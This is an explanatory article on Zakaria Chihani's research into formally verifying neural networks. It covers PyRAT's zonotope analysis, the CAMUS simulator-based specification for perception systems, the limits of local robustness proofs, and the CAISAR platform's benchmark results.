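# Zakaria Chihani on what formal methods can and cannot guarantee about neural networks

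## Chihani's work and how proofs about neural networks are made

Zakaria Chihani is a computer scientist at CEA List, a French public research institute for digital systems. He started its work on AI safety through formal methods and, by his own account, leads it. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for establishing what a program can and cannot do. They are mainly used for formal verification, which means proving that a program or model meets a stated property for every input in a stated set. Testing, by contrast, checks only selected inputs. The difference matters most for critical systems, whose failure can cause physical harm, serious economic loss or environmental damage.

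Neural networks now appear in such systems, and they differ from the software that most verification tools were built for. A network is a large function whose numerical parameters come from training on examples. In one respect it is simpler than an ordinary program. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025) note in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* that it has no loops and allocates no memory, and consists only of linear and non-linear operations on huge matrices. But CEA-List's *Verification of neural networks* (2026) points out that these very large algebraic calculations have no obvious link to the result they produce. An engineer who reads the code of a braking controller can find the line that applies the brake, but a network has no such line. Chihani and his co-authors have worked on how much of the assurance that proof gives for conventional software carries over to networks.

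### From proof checking to critical software

Chihani studied at Badji Mokhtar – Annaba University in Algeria before earning two graduate degrees and a doctorate in France, as Jardin (2022) recounts in *Activity Report 2021*, CEA List's yearly review. His doctoral supervisor was the logician Dale Miller, who ran ProofCert, which the European Research Council funded from 2012 to 2016. Chihani defended his thesis, on the certification of first-order proofs, on 2 November 2015. It addressed the problem that theorem provers, programs that search for mathematical proofs, record their results in very different forms and seldom accept one another's. In *Foundational proof certificates in first-order logic* (2013), Chihani, Miller and Renaud proposed a common framework for these records, so that one relatively simple checker could confirm that a record from any prover expands into a formal proof.

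In 2015 he joined CEA List's software safety and security laboratory, and in 2017 he turned to AI, when few people were studying its security. CEA List develops Frama-C, a suite that analyses C programs. In his 2023 slides, *Characterizing AI Trustworthiness through Formal and Empirical Methods*, Chihani cites decades of use of such tools in critical software and hardware as the background to his team's neural network verifier. He also names Frama-C and Why3, a platform for program proof, as precedents for CAISAR, the team's platform for running many analysis tools through one interface. Speaking to Jardin about the companies that depend on the research, he said, "Our tools simply have to work, and they have to work well."

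A CEA job notice describes AISER, a newer AI safety, explainability and robustness group in the same laboratory, and Chihani's slides describe the group's role in SAIF, a French research project on safe AI. The latest dated record of his position is the title page of Durand's doctoral thesis, *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability* (2025), which lists him as engineer-researcher and co-supervisor. Durand defended the thesis on 19 December 2025.

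The public record contains few personal statements of Chihani's views. It consists mainly of co-authored papers, so most of his published arguments are joint positions. These papers include CAMUS, a proposal for specifying what perception systems must do. The other sources are the slides, a personal web page, a few quoted remarks and a tutorial from June 2020. In the tutorial, Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and Chihani (2020) put the central question conditionally, asking whether, given a specification, one can prove that a network will never make a mistake.

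### What a proof has to establish

A specification is a precise statement of the property to be proved. For a network N, it usually consists of the set X of inputs it covers and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The network meets the specification when every input in X produces an output in Y, written N(X) ⊆ Y.

Lemesle and colleagues give an example from ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Three inequalities define X: the intruding aircraft is distant, it flies slowly, and the aircraft carrying the system flies fast. Y contains the outputs in which the score for the advice "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500. Because each input is a physical quantity, an engineer can say what X means. Nobody has a comparable formula for "there is a pedestrian in this image". For images, verifiers therefore often work with local robustness, the property that a model's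 answer on one given input stays the same under every perturbation up to a stated size. For a model f that returns a class, an input x and a size ε, the property is:

for all x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

The double bars stand for a distance between inputs. Lemesle and colleagues measure this distance as the largest change in any single coordinate, so in an image ε limits how much each pixel may change, but all the pixels may change at once.

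A verifier tries to prove that a model has a given property or to find a counterexample. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it can prove or disprove every property it accepts. A verifier that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless. Soundness is still essential for a critical system, because an unsound verifier can put a false assurance into a safety file, whereas an incomplete one leaves work undone.

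### Exact methods and their cost

Much of the difficulty comes from ReLU, a simple function that returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Networks alternate linear layers, which multiply and add, with nonlinear activation functions, and ReLU is a common one. If the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, the whole network becomes linear, and a computer can use linear programming to check a property made of linear inequalities in polynomial time. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations of signs.

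Exact methods search through these patterns without approximating anything. One such method uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula with arithmetic has a solution. The formula describes the network and states that the property fails, so any solution is a counterexample, and if no solution exists the property holds. Mixed-integer programming turns the same question into an optimisation problem, using a variable restricted to 0 or 1 for the state of each ReLU. Both approaches take a lot of computation, and the first SMT-based tools handled only small networks.

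Better engineering can reduce this computation but probably cannot avoid it in every case, because the problem is NP-hard. That means it is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a logical puzzle for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on all instances. A 3-SAT instance is a list of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations by "or", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) shows how to build such a puzzle out of ReLUs. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃) equals 0 when all three variables are 0 and 1 when at least one of them is 1, so it computes "or". Subtracting a variable from 1 computes "not". Since a network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, the construction adds the expression ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5,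 which on that range equals zero only when r is exactly 0 or 1. The finished network can reach the output that means "all clauses satisfied" exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Restricting the shape of the network does not help much. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) proves that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) extends the result to narrow networks by storing all the truth values of a puzzle in the base-four digits of one number. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) sets an upper limit on the difficulty by showing that the problem is in NP, since guessing each ReLU's state correctly leaves only a linear program to solve. These are all worst-case results, and a trained network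 may be far easier to verify than one built to encode a puzzle.

### Abstract interpretation on a small example

Abstract interpretation gives up exactness for speed. It computes an over-approximation, a set guaranteed to contain every possible output, and checks the property on that set. The analyst first chooses a kind of shape, called an abstract domain, and encloses the input set X in one. The tool then passes the shape through the network layer by layer, using rules that may enlarge it but never leave out a value the network can reach. If the final shape lies inside Y, so does N(X), which proves the property. Chihani states in his slides that a property that holds on the over-approximation also holds for any concrete behaviour of the model.

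The simplest domain gives each quantity an interval, with a lower and an upper bound. It is cheap, since each operation on the network costs on average only two operations on bounds. A network with one input shows what it can miss. Let x lie in [0, 1], let two neurons compute the same value, h₁ = h₂ = ReLU(x), and let the output be

y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5.

The property to prove is that y is positive. This is true because h₁ and h₂ always cancel, so y is always 0.5. Interval analysis, however, bounds each quantity separately. For x in [0, 1], it gives h₁ in [0, 1] and h₂ in [0, 1]. The bounds on h₁ − h₂ are then 0 − 1 and 1 − 0, or [−1, 1], which puts y in [−0.5, 1.5]. The proof fails because that interval includes negative numbers.

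The network has no counterexample, meaning an actual input on which it violates the property. For y to equal −0.5, h₁ would have to be 0 while h₂ was 1, and no value of x produces that combination. The failure comes entirely from the intervals, which don't record that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same x. Durand calls this the dependency problem and illustrates its simplest form with x − x, which interval arithmetic puts in [−1, 1] for x in [0, 1], though the answer is always 0.

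One remedy is to split the input range and analyse each piece separately. Splitting it into halves gives y in [0, 1], which still includes zero. With quarters, h₁ and h₂ each range over an interval of width 0.25, so their difference lies in [−0.25, 0.25] and y lies in [0.25, 0.75] on every piece. Since the four pieces cover [0, 1], this proves that y is positive for every input in the range.

The number of cases grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Cutting each input into four pieces makes 4 cases for one input and 4⁵ = 1,024 for five, which a computer can check easily. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, which makes 4^784 cases, or about 10^472, more than any computer will ever be able to check.

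### How PyRAT reduces the number of cases

PyRAT, the Python Reachability Assessment Tool, is a neural network verifier that CEA has developed since 2019. Chihani presents it as part of his team's work, but he did not co-write the paper that describes it. That paper is by Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, who list only Serge Durand and Samuel Akinwande as other main contributors. Chihani did co-write a 2022 workshop paper on one of PyRAT's splitting methods, with Durand, Lemesle, Caterina Urban and François Terrier. PyRAT analyses the trained network layer by layer, not Python source code, although CEA-List's *Reliable neural network AIs, guaranteed* (2022) presents it as an adaptation of the principle behind Frama-C to Python.

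Its first way of saving work is to use shapes that keep track of dependencies. A zonotope describes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared "noise symbols", which can each take any value from −1 to 1. In the example above, x becomes 0.5 + 0.5e₁. Since x is never negative, ReLU leaves it unchanged, so h₁ and h₂ are both 0.5 + 0.5e₁. Their difference is exactly zero, so y = 0.5 and the proof needs no cutting.

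Zonotopes lose precision when a ReLU is unstable, meaning that its input can be either negative or positive. Widen the range of x to [−1, 1] and this happens to both neurons. PyRAT then replaces each ReLU by a sloping band that contains it, and describes the width of the band with a fresh noise symbol:

h₁ = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e₂ and h₂ = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e₃.

The terms in x cancel, but e₂ and e₃ do not, so the computed range for y is [0, 1]. This is half as wide as the interval result but still not a proof. Splitting the input range at x = 0 completes the proof. For x ≤ 0 both neurons output 0, and for x ≥ 0 both output x, so y is exactly 0.5 in both cases.

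PyRAT also supports constrained zonotopes, which add linear inequalities (a ReLU's output is at least zero and at least its input) and so give tighter results but take more computation. Hybrid zonotopes represent every ReLU exactly, but they require solving a mixed-integer problem at the end, which brings the same heavy computation as the exact methods.

The second way to save computation is to cut the input range only where a cut is likely to help. PyRAT analyses the whole range first. If the result is inconclusive, it scores each input by multiplying the width of that input's range by the strength of its influence on the property, as recorded in the zonotope. It cuts the range of the input with the highest score, then cuts further only the pieces that remain undecided. The 2022 workshop paper is about this score. For networks with many inputs, PyRAT can split on a ReLU instead. It analyses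 negative and positive inputs to the ReLU separately, and the ReLU is linear in each case. Such a split often constrains many of the network's inputs at once. Given unlimited time, splitting on ReLUs makes PyRAT complete on ReLU networks, though the number of cases can double with every unstable ReLU.

An analysis ends in one of four verdicts: true, false with a counterexample, unknown, or timeout. Over-approximation alone is poor at showing that a property fails, so PyRAT also runs the original network on random inputs and on inputs chosen to provoke an error (adversarial attacks).

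Lemesle and colleagues compared these options on four sets of properties. The Mooring set is for a network with 7 inputs and 75 hidden neurons that detects broken mooring lines on offshore platforms. LinearizeNN has 4 inputs and ACAS Xu has 5. The CIFAR-100 set consists of local robustness properties on 100 small photographs, for a network with 2.5 million parameters. The table gives the number of properties each method proved.

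| Method | Mooring (4) | LinearizeNN (60) | ACAS Xu (186) | CIFAR-100 (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Constrained zonotopes | 0 | 10 | 42 | 8 |
| Zonotopes, splitting inputs | 4 | 58 | 133 | not reported |
| Constrained zonotopes, splitting inputs | 4 | 58 | 138 | 8 |
| Constrained zonotopes, splitting ReLUs | 4 | 19 | 83 | 32 |
| Hybrid zonotopes | 4 | 11 | 22 | all timed out |

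Splitting the inputs works very well when there are few of them, but it can still take many analyses. Each of the four mooring properties took between 879 and 10,113 analyses with plain zonotopes, and between 253 and 1,067 with constrained zonotopes and ReLU splitting. On photographs, splitting the inputs proved nothing that constrained zonotopes had not already proved, while splitting ReLUs raised the number of images proved robust from 8 to 32. PyRAT found counterexamples for 12 of the other images. The remaining 56 are undecided, as the one-input example was before its range was split, so the network may or may not be robust on them.

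Soundness also depends on how rounding is handled, because the proofs are about real numbers and computers round. PyRAT can account for this by rounding every bound in the pessimistic direction, but users can turn this off to gain speed, and it works only on ordinary processors, not on the graphics processors that large networks need. Lemesle and colleagues ran the CIFAR-100 experiments on a graphics processor, so those 32 proofs lack the protection against rounding error that PyRAT can give on smaller networks.

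## Stating what a perception system must do

A verifier such as PyRAT needs a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs before it can start. For a perception task, whose input is raw sensor data such as a camera image, X is very hard to supply. *CAMUS* (Certifying Autonomous deep Models Using Simulators), a 2019 paper by Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, starts from this difficulty. Chihani co-supervised Julien Girard-Satabin's doctoral thesis, and the other two authors, Guillaume Charpiat and Marc Schoenauer, worked at the French institute Inria.

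### The missing definition of a pedestrian

Girard-Satabin and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that must not run over pedestrians. They split this into two requirements, that the car detects every pedestrian and that it avoids every pedestrian it has detected. The second concerns positions and commands, which a formula can describe. The first has to begin "for every image that contains a pedestrian", and nobody has a formula that picks out those images. Any grid of colour values is an image, and most such grids are noise. The formula would have to separate street scenes from noise and then identify the pedestrians in them, in any weather and from any camera angle. They add that a procedure that could do this without error would already have solved the car's perception problem.

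ACAS Xu avoids the difficulty because its inputs are physical quantities, which an engineer can bound directly. Each of its networks receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the intruding aircraft, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It outputs scores for five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. But the aircraft's sensors and its communications with the ground supply the inputs, so a proof about ACAS Xu assumes that perception has already happened elsewhere.

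Other researchers describe the same obstacle. Some months before CAMUS, *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) reported it for an Audi network that computes a car's next waypoint from camera images. Seshia, a computer scientist who works on verified AI, asks in a set of slides, "How do you specify 'a car'?" The SAIF project's kick-off slides, *Safe AI through Formal Methods* (2023), name Chihani beside the coordinator, Caterina Urban, and give "what is a human in an image?" as an example of what is hard to specify.

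The circularity affects definitions that start from an image and work back to its content. Going from content to image is much easier, since a graphics program can draw a pedestrian at a chosen spot without being able to recognise one. CAMUS relies on this difference.

### Using a simulator as the definition

Car makers already use simulators to train and test perception software. A simulator g takes a list s of scene parameters, such as the road layout, the weather and the position of each pedestrian, and returns an image g(s). A perception module p estimates those parameters from the image alone, giving s′ = p(g(s)). A reasoning module r then turns the estimate into a driving command.

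Because the process starts from s, the correct answer exists before the image does, and nobody has to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The ideal property is that p recovers the scene exactly, so that p(g(s)) = s for every s in the set S of possible scenes. Girard-Satabin and colleagues relax this to allow a tolerance ε:

for all s in S, ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε.

The bars now measure the distance between two scenes rather than two images. Unlike local robustness, the property covers every image the simulator can produce. The comparison can leave out parameters that don't matter for safety, such as decorative details.

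A separate proof deals with r. Suppose that s is the distance to a pedestrian, that the first proof gives ε = 2 m, and that the second shows that r brakes whenever the estimated distance is below 32 m. For every simulated pedestrian nearer than 30 m, the estimate is below 30 + 2 = 32 m, so the two proofs together establish that the car brakes. Because of the tolerance, the car may also brake for a pedestrian at any distance up to 34 m.

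Splitting the system this way lets a manufacturer prove p once and reuse it with a different r for each country's traffic rules. It also goes against the trend in the field toward training a single network to go straight from image to command, which often works better. Girard-Satabin and colleagues acknowledge this and compare their restriction to the coding rules for critical software, which ban some convenient constructions to make programs safer.

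No perception module can satisfy the formula, however, if two very different scenes look the same. Suppose a parked van completely hides a pedestrian, so the image is the same whether the pedestrian is 10 m or 20 m away. The module gives the same estimate in both cases, so it is wrong by at least 5 m in one of them. More generally, if the property holds and g(s₁) = g(s₂), then ‖s₁ − s₂‖ ≤ 2ε. The CAMUS papers state that if the property allows a tolerance, the simulator can give different scenes the same image. This is correct only if those scenes are nearly the same. The specification therefore needs an exception for hidden pedestrians, and someone must decide how much of a person must be visible for the property to apply.

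### The experiment

Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues announced a proof on a toy problem in the abstract of the first version, but left the results for a later version. They supplied them when they published *CAMUS* at the ECAI conference in 2020. The "simulator" is a short Python script that draws black-and-white images of N by N pixels, in which each white pixel is an obstacle. The network should answer "change direction" if the lower half of the image, the danger zone, contains an obstacle and "no change" otherwise. Its two hidden layers have half and a quarter as many neurons as the image has pixels, or about 24 and 12 neurons for the largest images.

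The team wrote ONNX2SMT, a tool that translates a trained network into a logical formula. They manually added the property to check and the constraint that every pixel is 0 or 1, then gave the result to four SMT solvers with a one-hour limit. The table shows how long each solver took to prove that no counterexample exists.

| Image size | Possible black-and-white images | z3 | CVC4 | Yices | COLIBRI |
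|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 512 | 0.04 s | 0.08 s | timed out | unknown |
| 5 by 5 | 33,554,432 | 30.2 s | 61.2 s | timed out | timed out |
| 7 by 7 | about 5.6 × 10^14 | 434 s | timed out | timed out | timed out |

The proof shows that the network never misses an obstacle in the danger zone. A network that always answered "change direction" would also pass that check, so the paper also defines a second property that rules out false alarms. It calls the network "always correct" but gives only one set of running times.

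For 3 by 3 images the proof adds little, because the 461 training images and 51 test images together make up all 512 cases. For larger sizes, its value depends on how many images it covers. The paper counts only 19,650 samples for 7 by 7 images, which is exactly the number with at most three obstacles. A computer could test a network this small on all of them almost instantly. But the stated constraint, that each pixel is 0 or 1, doesn't limit the number of obstacles, so under that constraint the proof covers all 5.6 × 10^14 images. Testing them at a billion per second would take more than six days. The paper's illustrations show 9 by 9 images, though it reports no proof at that size. There are about 2.4 × 10^24 such images, and testing them at the same speed would take about 77 million years.

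The experiment therefore shows that a solver can cover far more cases than the 1,000 images used for training and testing, but it doesn't test the main idea of CAMUS. An obstacle here is a white pixel in the lower half of the image, which anyone can define directly, and the CAMUS paper acknowledges that this makes the split between perception and reasoning unnecessary. The formula also contains only a constraint on pixels, not a working simulator.

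CEA List's *Trusted AI* (2020) announced validation on a full-scale system as the next stage, and the project page, *Formal proofs of neural networks trained with simulators*, lists larger images as "in progress". The abstract of Girard-Satabin's thesis, which he defended in November 2021, still presents CAMUS as a theoretical framework, alongside a parallel verification algorithm and a prototype platform (LRI, *Verification and validation of Machine Learning techniques*, 2021).

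### What the simulator leaves out

A CAMUS proof covers only what the simulator can generate. If the simulator never draws a person in a wheelchair, the proof does not apply to images of wheelchair users. Girard-Satabin and colleagues state their result "under the hypothesis" that the simulator describes all possible data, which is true of the toy problem by construction. For real use, they require simulated images to be realistic and sufficiently diverse. They offer no way to prove either, and could hardly do so, since they hold that nobody can characterise the set of plausible images. The proposal moves the undefined part of the problem from the specification to the choice of simulator. This is still an improvement, because engineers can inspect a list of scene parameters and notice that wheelchairs are missing.

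The second limitation is that a solver must reason about g as well as p. A realistic driving simulator may have thousands or millions of parameters, and its rendering code is far more complicated than a network's layers. The first version of the paper calls the description of these procedures "a key problem that we plan to address later". The published version repeats this, suggests a special language for describing scenes, and warns that the problem will remain computationally difficult even with a good description.

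*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much broader research programme that faces the same two limitations. Its methods have three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system's outputs meet the specification. In CAMUS the simulator serves as the world model, although it produces only images and does not predict the consequences of actions.

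Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that the physical world has no complete symbolic model. Physics, chemistry and biology do not provide complete rules for deriving what a machine will do, so any guarantee is about an approximation of the world. He points out that self-driving cars, despite heavy investment, come with no proof that they will not crash. Neither his objection nor the proposal he criticises is directed at Chihani, but the objection applies to any proof that uses a simulator in place of the world.

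Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model need only be a sound over-approximation of what can happen, not an exact description. For example, a model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees can still support a proof. She also recommends monitoring the system in use and switching to a trusted backup when observations contradict the model. In the discussion below her post, a critic who had attended the proposal's drafting workshop calls it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, answers that engineers can choose a narrower property. For instance, they can stop a DNA synthesiser from making a pathogen without simulating a human body, by having the machine refuse every sequence that is not on an approved list.

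Omohundro's answer works for DNA because a sequence is already a string of symbols, just as the inputs of ACAS Xu are already physical quantities. Camera images have no such ready-made description. Ammann's answer carries over in principle, but it requires a set that contains every image the camera could really produce. The set of all possible pixel grids meets that requirement but is useless, because it includes noise from which no module could recover a scene. A simulator gives a much smaller and more useful set, but nobody can show that it contains every real image. Dickson's objection still holds for perception until someone can find and justify a set between these extremes.

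### Learned simulators and renderers inside the proof

Researchers have made more progress on including the simulator in the proof. In *Generate and Verify*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) trained a small neural network to imitate a driving simulator. The network takes a car's distance from a lane marking and its angle to it, and draws a 16 by 16 pixel image. They connected it to a perception network that estimates the distance from the image, and used an SMT solver to check whether the estimate is always within 0.25 m of the true distance. This is the CAMUS property with one parameter to recover. The combined network has 2 inputs instead of 256 pixels, which makes verification much easier, and any counterexample is a distance and an angle that an engineer can interpret. But correctness holds only "modulo the learned decoder", so errors in the imitation become errors in the specification.

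Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, apply this approach to emergency braking. Their proofs cover the image generator, the perception network, the controller and the car's motion, with images of 32 by 32 pixels. They divide the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. A cell is verified if every start in it is safe, and falsified if the simulated car fails from at least one. With an existing greyscale image generator, they verified 6,536 cells and falsified the other 3,464, whereas the best earlier method had left 3,868 undecided. With their own colour image generator, they settled more than 80% of the cells, and nearly all the rest had yet to be analysed.

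These results are a large advance on 7 by 7 images, but the link to a real camera remains empirical. The greyscale generator, for which the proof is complete, reproduces the scene poorly, scoring 0.449 on a measure of structural similarity (1 means identical images) against 0.823 for the new colour generator. Even the reference images come from a simulator. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces.

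Researchers also disagree about how much variation a generator should have. *CAMUS* leaves random processes to future work. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a generator that draws exactly one image for each state of the vehicle, to avoid spurious variation that makes proofs harder. Akinwande and colleagues reply that such a model ignores changes in lighting and weather, which are much of what makes perception difficult. They therefore give their generator a few extra inputs for physical conditions, each with a stated range, so that a reader can tell which conditions a proof covers. This is the better choice for a safety argument, because a proof about one image per state does not cover the same road at dusk.

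*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach and analyses the rendering program itself. It works with scenes made of coloured, partly transparent blobs called Gaussian splats, which software can reconstruct from photographs. It computes lower and upper bounds on the colour of every pixel across a range of camera positions and angles, and it handles scenes with up to 750,000 blobs. This applies abstract interpretation to a renderer and provides much of the description of g that *CAMUS* postponed. The bounds are sound for the reconstructed scene, but they do not cover a pedestrian who was not in the photographs.

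Another approach is to use a trained recogniser as the specification. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes, for example, training a second network to recognise stop signs and proving that the driving network responds correctly whenever the second network detects one. This requires no simulator, but the proof does not cover signs that the second network misses. The paper recommends training the two networks on different data to avoid systematic errors.

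Girard-Satabin has since approached specification through programming languages. He co-wrote *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) with Cordeiro, Daggitt and others, but not Chihani. The paper argues that most attempts to define correctness depend on knowing which inputs a network will receive in use. Better languages can make that assumption explicit, but checking it requires observation. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore adds a validation step after the proof, which measures how well the model's assumptions hold in the deployed system. Its two case studies are a synthetic navigation task and a simple control problem in which a car must climb a hill.

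## Local robustness, whole-system safety and the cost of proof

Most proofs about image classifiers establish local robustness, because an engineer can state it for any image x and perturbation size ε without defining what the image shows. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot et al., 2025), whose last author is Chihani, gives this explanation but calls the focus too narrow and describes an urgent need for languages that can express other properties. CEA-List adds that the usual benchmark problems are far removed from industrial users' needs.

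### What local robustness leaves out

The definition compares f(x′) with f(x), not with the correct answer. A network that classifies a pedestrian as a road sign is locally robust if it misclassifies every nearby image the same way. A network that gives the same output for every input is robust at every x and for every ε.

Local robustness also covers only inputs close to the chosen ones. Proofs for 100 photographs cover 100 regions around them and establish nothing about photographs outside those regions. The regions are often tiny. Several benchmarks use an ε of 1/255, which is one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Another covers camera movements, some of only ten micrometres, which is less than the width of a human hair. *PyRAT's successful performance in a formal verification competition*, from CEA-List, gives the example of proving that a network still recognises road signs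 in rain or low light. Proving local robustness at such a small ε would not show this, because a raindrop changes some pixels far more. The proof would need a description of what rain does to an image.

Requiring robustness at every input does not work either. Suppose a classifier calls image a "cat" and image b "dog", with pixel values between 0 and 1. Blend one into the other in 255 equal steps:

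xₖ = a + (k/255)(b − a), for k = 0, 1, …, 255.

No step changes any pixel by more than 1/255. The classifier labels the first image "cat" but not the last, so its answer must change between two consecutive images. The same argument works for any ε on any connected input space, with shorter steps if necessary. Therefore, only a classifier that always gives the same answer satisfies the global property.

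Proving local robustness also does little to show that a whole system is safe. A car with a robust classifier can still hit a pedestrian if its brakes respond too late. When one network feeds another, proving each one robust separately does not prove that the combination is robust. A proof that the first network's top class stays the same does not limit how much its other scores change, and the second network may receive all of them.

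### The case for local robustness

If two images look identical to a person, they have the same correct label, so a classifier that labels them differently is wrong about at least one. A violation of local robustness at a small ε is therefore a real defect, and it can be found without defining what a pedestrian is. A proof of local robustness also rules out every attack within ε, including ones nobody has invented yet.

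Researchers can deal with the constant network by measuring certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equally common classes, a constant network scores 10%. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures for networks trained to be robust. With ε = 2/255, one network classified 83.54% of test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.04%. With ε = 8/255, the figures for a network of the same design were 57.19% and 35.49%, so protection against larger changes came with much lower ordinary accuracy.

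Local robustness is thus best understood as a way to extend the test result for one image to everything near it. This gives strong evidence about noise and attacks close to known inputs, but weak evidence that a car will avoid pedestrians, because an accident may begin with a scene unlike any in the test set.

### Moving the specification into the network

Most verifiers read properties in a standard format called VNN-LIB. Its first version allows lower and upper bounds on each input and output, and comparisons between outputs. This suits local robustness. For a 32-by-32-pixel colour image and a network with 100 classes, the file contains 6,144 bounds on the 3,072 inputs and 99 comparisons between the original class and the others. But that version cannot describe two networks at once, or a calculation on the inputs, so an engineer who compresses a network cannot use it to state that the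 new outputs stay close to the old ones.

CAISAR, the platform that Alberti and colleagues describe, accepts properties in WhyML, the specification language of the Why3 platform, and translates them for nine verification tools. When VNN-LIB cannot express part of a property, CAISAR moves that part into the network. This is possible because the standard file format for networks describes a graph of operations, and additions and multiplications are operations like any other. Take the property

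nn₂(nn₁(x₁), x₁ + e) + nn₁(x₀) > 0,

which involves two networks, a sum on the inputs, and one network's output feeding the other. CAISAR builds a new network, nn₃, with inputs x₀, x₁ and e. Inside it, one copy of nn₁ processes x₁ and an addition computes x₁ + e. Both results go to nn₂, a second copy of nn₁ processes x₀, and a final addition combines the two outputs. The property becomes

nn₃(x₀, x₁, e) > 0,

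which is a bound on the output of a single network, so existing verifiers can accept it without modification. Benchmark designers had already used this trick by hand. As Ladner and colleagues report, one team put sines and cosines into a network for power grids because VNN-LIB did not support them.

### The embedding gap in ACAS Xu

The same technique addresses the embedding gap, the difference between the property an expert states in real-world terms and the one the verifier checks on the network's encoded inputs. The ACAS Xu property described earlier limits the score for "clear of conflict" to 1,500. The trained network, however, works with rescaled numbers. Its raw output o corresponds to the score

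373.94992 × o + 7.518884,

so the limit of 1,500 becomes (1,500 − 7.518884) / 373.94992, or about 3.991. The inputs need similar conversions, and neither the VNN-LIB file nor the network records them. An engineer who forgot the conversion and entered 1,500 as the limit on the raw output would be allowing scores up to about 560,932. A verifier could then correctly prove a property that had nothing to do with the intended limit.

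With CAISAR, the user states the property in the original units and writes the conversion formulas. CAISAR then adds the corresponding operations before and after the network. The user can still get the formulas wrong, but a reviewer can now see them beside the property.

Alberti and colleagues ran verifiers on ten ACAS Xu properties, first in rescaled form and then with the conversion included. Most runs were limited to about four minutes. In the table, a property counts as settled if the verifier gave the right answer, as judged by the other tools' results.

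| Verifier | Settled, rescaled form | Settled, conversion included | False counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Marabou | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| maraboupy (Marabou's Python interface) | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 2 | 0 |

With the conversion included, four of PyRAT's six proofs became timeouts. Alberti and colleagues write that with PyRAT their technique "preserves the verification outcome for all properties", which is true only in the sense that PyRAT never contradicted itself. On the fourth property, it needed 25 seconds for the rescaled form but timed out after 246 seconds with the conversion included. They attribute such overhead to CAISAR splitting the input into single numbers, when verifiers work best on large arrays. But nnenum hardly slowed down, though it lost three answers to crashes caused by a known bug in the part that reads network files. Marabou failed on every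 converted property because it does not support one of the operations that CAISAR inserts.

The false counterexamples show that a guarantee also depends on the tool and its arithmetic. One of the five concerned a property in its rescaled form, which Marabou itself had proved. Alberti and colleagues suspect rounding, since CAISAR writes numbers in double precision and these networks compute in single precision. A false counterexample is less dangerous than a false proof because running the network on it exposes the mistake, and there is no check that simple for a false proof.

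Organisers of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, have met the same problem. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found that a counterexample could violate a property on one machine but not on another. They suggest, as a long-term remedy, requiring each verifier to output a proof that another program can check. Chihani's doctoral work pursued the same aim for theorem provers. The best method in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2026) shortened such proofs by 37% to 82% and added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

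### Several networks and other kinds of model

The CAISAR paper also tests two properties that the original VNN-LIB cannot express. In the first, one network's output feeds into a second network, whose answer must not change when the original input changes by up to 0.01. nnenum and PyRAT timed out after an hour. Maraboupy returned "invalid", which Alberti and colleagues think most likely means that it found a counterexample. That result needs an independent check because Maraboupy gave false alarms on ACAS Xu. The second property states that two networks' first outputs never differ by more than 0.125 when each of the five inputs lies between 0 and 1. All the verifiers timed out. CAISAR can express these properties, but the experiments do not show that current tools can prove them.

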